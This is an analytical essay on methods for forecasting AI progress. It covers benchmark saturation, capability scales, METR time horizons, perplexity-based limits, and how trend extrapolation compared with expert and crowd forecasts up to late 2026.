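The writer Gwern, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, describes progress as "stacked sigmoids", or S-curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if a new method arrives in time. Go programs stalled from about 2012 to 2015, when gains from the Monte Carlo method were running out and neural networks had not yet replaced it. A smooth long-term trend can therefore depend on a series of inventions, and the timely arrival of past ones doesn't guarantee that the next will come on time.

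### What could warn of a break?

Forecasters can watch who is entering a field and how much they can spend. The entrants' numbers of staff and processors matter most where the existing trend comes from small groups, as it did in Go. Forecasters can then use the estimated gain from each doubling of computation to roughly size the jump, or at least the part that hardware can explain.

It also helps to plot each method separately instead of recording only the best result. In the early 1950s, the record speed for carrying a payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by an aeroplane. The record didn't include rockets because none could fly far enough. But the physics of unpowered flight meant that a missile would have to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, 24 times the record. AI Impacts notes that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have predicted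 the jump and its approximate size.

When an advance depends on crossing a threshold, the forecaster should measure whatever is holding the system back, such as the range of an aeroplane or the reliability of one step in a long task. When the problem changes, the forecaster should ask what the current method depends on. AlphaFold 2, for example, used shared evolutionary history, which antibodies and their targets lack.

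A recent break from a trend may mean that more will follow. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The first of the new superconductors, in 1986, was 26 years ahead of its trend, and the second, a year later, was 140 years ahead. The first AlphaFold had a modest lead in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 later had a much larger one. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster should not assume a return to the old rate after a jump.

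An irregular record is also a reason for caution. All ten trends that sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential had discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Breaks are hardest to foresee when they come from a new method with only one or two results. RGN, a program that trained the whole process of protein structure prediction together, did badly in 2018, and forecasters could not tell from one low score how quickly the idea would improve.

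## How are trends in language-model benchmarks extended, and what can go wrong?

The Swedish chess list could run for 39 years because the rules of chess stayed the same and no program reached a maximum rating. Most language-model benchmarks have a maximum score. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores cluster near the top and no longer show differences between models. Developers then move to a harder test, and forecasters have to start a new record of scores.

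Only part of each short benchmark record is useful for extending a trend. Scores hardly move while a test is too hard for the models, so the earliest results give little idea of when they will start to rise. Test questions also leak into training data, so the latest scores may partly reflect memorization.

CASP prevented leaks by choosing new proteins for every round, and it could keep the same scoring rule because a laboratory can measure each protein's structure. Exam questions and programming tasks have no common measure like this. As substitutes, forecasters have tried estimating a single capability score from many benchmarks and measuring tasks by how long people take to do them.

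### Joining short records together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, links benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. If older models took tests A and B, and newer models took B and C, the results on B connect the other two. The method assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

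The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only gaps between the numbers matter, as with Elo ratings, so the team set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 12% and GPT-5 would score 90%.

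The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, scores on the made-up benchmark would rise from 12% to 90%, a gain of 1.05 units, in about 1.9 years. A steady trend in capability can therefore bring models close to the top score on one test after another.

Extending the line by three years from October 2025 adds 1.65 units and gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make this number meaningful, the paper converts it into METR's 50% time horizon:

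time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 108 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which has a capability of 2.51. This is close to METR's measurement of about two hours. The paper forecasts 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

That interval is too narrow. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end, and uncertainty about the yearly gain alone would produce almost all of that spread. An uncertainty of 0.22 units a year adds up to 0.66 units over three years, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.66), or 11.4. The interval therefore seems to leave out errors in the conversion formula and any change in the trend. Small errors in capability also become large errors in time, since an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%. At exactly 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of working day and night or 48 ordinary working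 weeks.

### What has happened to the forecast since 2025

The trend had already changed once. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because every later record-holder was a reasoning model. Two joined lines fit the history better than one, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units in spring 2024. The better fit was weak evidence by itself, because in simulations where progress never sped up, the same procedure still detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average.

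Later evidence supports the acceleration. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

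Suppose that this pace applies to the best models in general. Starting from 0.69 units a year, the missing 1.65 units would arrive as follows:

| Speed-up | Units a year | Capability reaches 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None, original forecast | 0.55 | October 2028 |
| 1.3 times | 0.90 | August 2027 |
| 2 times | 1.38 | end of 2026 |
| 3 times | 2.07 | summer 2026 |

Even the smallest speed-up makes the forecast more than a year too late. But the assessment covered one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

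A single capability score also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and the models' answers would stay the same.

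### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's measure doesn't need a separate unit, because its unit is human working time. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. Each model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits the curve

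P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time when t/h is a quarter, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. The hours describe the task, not the time the model spends working, and a model may finish an eight-hour task in less than two hours.

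The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). We can check it roughly with two models. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That is 1,500 times as long, or 10.6 doublings in 72 months, which gives 6.8 months per doubling.

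The paper noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, as version 1.1, and now puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gets about 3.5 months from the models of 2024 and 2025. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. A month of human work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings more:

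| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | spring 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | summer 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | spring 2027 |

The three dates are only about a year apart because the target is less than four doublings away. For a target ten doublings away, they would be almost three years apart.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated measurements include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

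### How solid are the hours?

Timing people on long tasks takes many hours. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The horizons of the newest models, which matter most to a forecaster, therefore depend largely on estimated task lengths.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons were much less certain. METR counts only successful human attempts, and including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

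An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. It does shift any forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

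The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are tenfold. If models improved at a constant rate, their progress would seem to speed up in this range and slow down after it.

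The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all came from software and research, and looks at other kinds of work, such as self-driving. Forecasters can't use the doubling time for software alone to determine the length of tasks AI can do in other domains.

### Testing a curve that flattens

Jones knew that Hex ratings would stop rising at perfect play. Time horizons have no known ceiling, so Ge and colleagues had to estimate one from the data when they fitted their S-curve in February 2026. An S-curve of this type is steepest at half its final height, and theirs was steepest on 6 June 2025. The longest horizons in mid-2025 were a little over two hours, so the curve should level off at four or five hours.

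Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the predicted ceiling, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is more than double that. METR may have measured the two models with different versions of its tasks, but this is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model, which learns by predicting text, and the other the reasoning that developers add afterwards. If each part improves tenfold, one after the other, the product rises a hundredfold and can look exponential until the later part levels off. In their fit, the base model's contribution grew fastest in November 2024, and the contribution from reasoning was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. The forecast stayed close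 to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

This model described the past quite well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict text changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But those figures began to improve quickly in early 2026, when the model implied that the base curve should be levelling off. Ge and colleagues had said that a new breakthrough would invalidate the plateau. That condition is fair, but it leaves out the hard part of the forecast, which is predicting whether and when a breakthrough will come. METR's November results also favour continued growth, though they came only four months after the two forecasts diverged.

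### Missing compute and a change of ruler

A forecaster might hope to avoid calendar time by plotting capability against compute. Jones could do so because he had trained every Hex player in the experiment and knew the compute behind each one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether the public record allows the same for language models, using 62 selected systems up to August 2026:

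| Type of system | Systems | Known training compute | Known METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight (free to download) | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Only seven systems can go on the graph, and the gaps are not random. None of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample has a published compute figure. A curve through the seven would therefore reflect what companies choose to disclose as well as the effect of compute.

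Even with good compute data, we might not be able to tell how much algorithms contribute to progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimate could range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending on which family of models is used for the comparison.

Costa also compared the seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its tasks. If the new version had simply multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a graph of new against old on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so one doubling on the old version equals 1.206 doublings on the new one. The revision changed the speed of the trend as well as its level:

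7 months / 1.206 = 5.8 months per doubling,

with no change in the models. The rest of the drop from 7 months to 4.3 would have to come from faster progress, or from the choice of a later starting date.

This correction is uncertain. Costa's 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling time of seven months could be corrected to anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Detecting a 10% change in slope would require measuring about 31 systems on both versions. METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023, so its long-run trend combines old results with new ones.

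Revisions to other benchmarks raise the same problem. Costa compared scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, with scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating them was close to 1 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentages, so whether the new test widened the differences between models depends on the scale. The chess list changed computers from time to time, but what counted as a win stayed the same.

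Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's record. An error in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52 at once, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements. Costa does not blame METR for this, and says METR's openness about its limits made the audit possible.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed tracking perplexity on text that the model has not seen. This measure doesn't depend on a set of exam questions or on how long tasks take people. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A log-perplexity of 0.90 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of 41% (e^(−0.90)), and one of 0.70 means 50%.

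Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI systems. His proposal included a forecast, based on recent progress, that further transformative capabilities would appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be.

The date of that forecast depends almost entirely on which part of the record one extends. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If it stood at about 0.88 when the trend broke, close to the figure for GPT-4.5, then

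(0.88 − 0.70)/0.022 = 8.2 years, or 2034, and

(0.88 − 0.70)/0.156 = 1.2 years, or spring 2027.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break came when OpenAI, after struggling for about two years to train larger base models, solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fast stretch is catching up, and a forecaster should not extend it for long. The break could also be due to a change OpenAI made during the period in how it divides text into tokens, or to the sample, which OpenAI admits is small.

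Companies' models are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model's average would put it past Pachocki's threshold although it predicts no better.

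### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic in December and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from the reply, with scores on a capability index:

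| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Ranking the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. The differences were smaller among three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

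Kaplan's other objections are about limits rather than forecasts. Developers could change the number by adjusting their training mix or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would rather track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

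In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, perplexity captures only about half of progress, and a cap on perplexity would miss the rest. Ivanov thinks that is far from certain, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into improvements that don't lower perplexity.

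The measures also differ on when progress sped up. OpenAI's perplexity breaks sharply from its trend in 2026, but two capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning. If the indices are right, the doubled pace at Anthropic may not extend to other companies, and a capability of 4.4 will come after the end of 2026.

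### Benchmark scores and useful work

A language-model benchmark usually stands in for some other activity, whereas a chess rating comes from playing chess and GDT_TS compares a predicted protein structure with the real one. A forecaster can therefore predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about the activity. For example, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions.

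Scores can also rise faster than models' ability to do useful work, because developers improve models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can easily check whether code runs or a sum is correct. In Epoch AI's April study, the three measures on which progress sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, which depends on judgement, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

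Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.3 months each. The comparison overstates the gap if the conversion from capability scores produces horizons that are too long, and research projects inside a company are much messier than METR's tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continues, moving the benchmark trend two years later will not correct the forecast, because the delay will keep growing.

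## How have trend forecasts fared against expert judgement?

We can compare trends with expert judgement only where people wrote down forecasts in advance, with a date or a probability, and we now know the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A 2016 survey of AI researchers produced one of the largest early collections.

### The 2016 survey and the World Series of Poker

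For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The 352 who responded were about a fifth of those contacted.

One milestone was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Asked how long it would take to have an even chance of this, the median respondent said three years, or 2019. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019. The survey also included questions about the probability at fixed dates, and Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer to get a median of 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2020.1 in one table of the 2016 results and 2021.4 in another. All these estimates are within about two years of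 Pluribus's win, but only the three-year estimate gives the correct year.

Counting Pluribus as a success takes some interpretation, because its matches did not reproduce tournament conditions. But the survey asked when a task would be feasible, which meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three judges agreed Pluribus met the milestone. Levermore (2023), who graded the whole list, also agreed.

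Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, close to the nine or so that the experts' probabilities implied. Alexander counts the same ten plus the school essay, which AI managed in 2023, the experts' median date. Other forecasts were less accurate. AI could write simple Python algorithms in 2021, five years early. It had still not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which the experts had been 90% sure it would do by then.

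Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to 0.27 if all their predicted dates had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

That sounds impressive, but a much simpler forecast does almost as well. Suppose someone knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones should happen, and gave each of them a 28% chance. The score would be

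(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²)/32 = 0.216.

So the experts were good at estimating how many milestones AI would reach, but their views about which ones it would reach added very little accuracy. Levermore's method rounds most probabilities down, which may hide some of the experts' skill. The score also depends on the verdicts about which milestones were reached, and it had moved from 0.19 to 0.21 when Levermore reconsidered just two of them.

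The forecasts were much worse when the survey was repeated in summer 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. The respondents expected that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, eight years after Pluribus. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and, in the judges' view, met five more milestones that the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

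Alexander suspects that many experts answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved back by three years. People who always say "five to ten years" about moderately hard tasks will look prescient if a breakthrough happens to come in that time.

### Crowds and simple trends

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Its forecasters gave about a 30% chance that an AI would beat a top human Go player in 2016, which rose to 90% after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. They gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

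The Brier score of the 30% and 64% forecasts together is 0.31, worse than answering 50% to both. But one match settled both questions, so the score is very weak evidence about the crowd's skill. The 30% forecast was also not fully independent, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

From early 2019, just after the first AlphaFold won CASP, Metaculus forecasters also gave more than an 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031. AlphaFold 2 arrived in 2020, but it doesn't meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough. Even a correct forecast with a twelve-year window shows little about when forecasters expected one.

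A larger sample gives a better idea of the crowd's ability. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Its advantage over the formula was only about 70% as large on AI questions as on all questions, perhaps only because the AI questions were harder.

The most direct comparison with trends comes from a 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They gave these probabilities to what later happened in AI:

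| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individuals, but it still did not beat the trend. This favours trend extrapolation, though many of the questions concerned subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and slow-moving quantities are easy to extrapolate. A program that assumed no change also beat the individuals, even though it would have forecast AI benchmarks very badly.

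Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, reports that forecasters he helped commission in 2021 also expected much slower progress on MATH than occurred.

Three of Brundage's forecasts for 2017 extended trends in Atari video game performance, and on average they were more accurate than two that relied on optimistic experts or on how fashionable the research was (Brundage, 2018, *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*). In one of the three, Brundage predicted that the best system's median score would reach 300% to 500% of a professional game tester's, and it reached 434%. The Atari forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better. The other two, on speech recognition and on transferring skills between tasks, were both wrong and averaged 0.43.

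But the winning Atari system used far more computation than earlier ones. The best system with comparable computation reached only 223%. If the forecasts had counted only such systems, all three would have failed, and their average would have been 0.45. The trend's apparent success therefore depends on whether gains from extra computation count as progress.

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 found that forecasters can predict benchmark scores well over a single year. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-Bench Verified (88% against 81%) and much too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Some who explained their Cybench forecasts had relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending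 earlier scores.

Extending a trend did not make the respondents' revenue forecasts accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three a year. Even threefold growth from $6.4 billion, the best later estimate for the end of 2024, gives only $19.2 billion.

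### Todd's review and the FrontierMath error

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

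This ranking depends on the period Todd chose. Progress sped up during those months, so the most optimistic group would have looked good even without special insight. A slower period could have reversed the order.

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel of experts who answer questions about AI every month, and then made formal forecasts. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also far too low, since AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd did better on time horizons, predicting six hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

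What would a simple trend have predicted for FrontierMath? The 2025 survey's starting figures were 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it, both from around the end of 2024. Two scores so close together don't give a usable yearly rate, so a forecaster would have had to decide how many years of ordinary progress the jump represented:

| Years of progress in the rise from 2% to 24% | Straight line, end of 2026 | Log-odds line, end of 2026 |
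|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 99% |
| 2 | 46% | 83% |
| 4 | 35% | 55% |

Todd's 32% is below every figure in the table, although a forecaster in August 2025 would also have considered scores from earlier that year. Todd gives two reasons for the error. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts used a rate between the old and new ones. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic scale as going from 10% to 20%.

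By the end of 2025, a forecaster had two scores a year apart, 24% and 40.7%. Extending those raw scores gives only 57% to 60% for the end of 2026. However, faulty questions gave the first version of FrontierMath a ceiling of about 57%, so the 94% in 2026 presumably comes from a corrected version. If that ceiling applied to the old scores, then 24% was really 42% of the available range, and 40.7% was 71%. The forecasts change dramatically:

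| Fit to the scores from the end of 2024 and 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, raw scores | 53% | 57% |
| Log-odds line, raw scores | 55% | 60% |
| Straight line, ceiling of 57% | 93% | 101% |
| Log-odds line, ceiling of 57% | 86% | 90% |

When the test's ceiling is corrected for faulty questions, an ordinary trend comes within eight points of the September result. This suggests that part of the surprise came from the test. But the correction uses hindsight and assumes that the faulty questions never earned a model any credit, so it can't show how much progress accelerated.

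### Did anyone foresee the proofs of 2026?

In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. In October, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain problems. In November, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers.

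Most forecasts that gave a date had put such results much later. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was that AI would take 43 years, until 2059, to routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals. According to Todd, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 for an AI working independently, though only 17 people had answered.

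Other forecasters were less pessimistic. On another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 people gave a 38% chance as of November 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. For 2030, experts and superforecasters both gave about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

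The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave a 40% probability for 2030. He was strongly influenced by Hassabis's remark at the beginning of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. That implied mid-2026, which was only a few months too early, though a different company solved one first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

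The historical record of the problems themselves would have been a poor guide. Mayland estimated that they had been open for an average of about 100 years and that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. That is one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining six within five years is

1 − (1 − 6/700)^5 = 4%.

Even the cautious experts, at 20%, did better than this by allowing for progress in AI.

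Benchmark trends were a partial warning. The Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 and the rising FrontierMath scores suggested that AI would soon solve very hard problems with known answers. But nobody knew what score would correspond to proving something new, and AI had no record on famous open problems from which to extrapolate. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and proving new results, and gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by December 2027. Mayland didn't know how much weight to give the benchmarks. None of these forecasts covered the Unique Games Conjecture, which is not a Millennium problem.

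Some of the forecasts are still formally open. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication, so it can't recognise the 2026 proofs before late 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule and will get an excellent score, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

Language models are not yet a better source of such forecasts. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right about whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". The dates it predicted were on average 9.5 months too late.

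### A scorecard, and the cases people remember

This table combines resolved forecasts from this case and earlier ones. "Trend" means the forecasters extended past results, although they still had to judge where to start the trend and which measure to use.

| Made in | Forecast | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Go programs pass the best humans in four years (Yamashita) | trend | 2016, one year late |
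| 2014 | the same, in ten years (Coulom) | expert | 2016, eight years early |
| 2015–16 | 30% that AI beats a top Go player in 2016 | crowd | happened |
| 2016 | AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019 | expert survey | 2019 |
| 2016 | AI writes simple Python algorithms by 2026 | expert survey | 2021 |
| 2017 | best median Atari score of 300–500% | trend | 434%, with more computation |
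| 2018 | mean protein score of about 85 by 2022 (AlQuraishi) | trend | 84.6 in 2020 |
| 2022 | 8.6% for Olympiad gold in 2025 | expert | happened |
| 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem by about 2054 | expert survey | 2026 |
| 2025 | FrontierMath at 40% by the end of 2025 | crowd | 40.7% |
| 2025 | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | expert | 94% by September 2026 |

The trend forecasts look best, but they are not a fair sample. People went back to Yamashita's and AlQuraishi's forecasts because AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 had made them interesting. People had little reason to publish or remember a Go or protein extrapolation that gave a silly answer.

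AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme. By August 2026, only one of the five settled predictions had come true. The misses included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. This selection makes forecasters look far too optimistic, while Todd's review makes them look too cautious.

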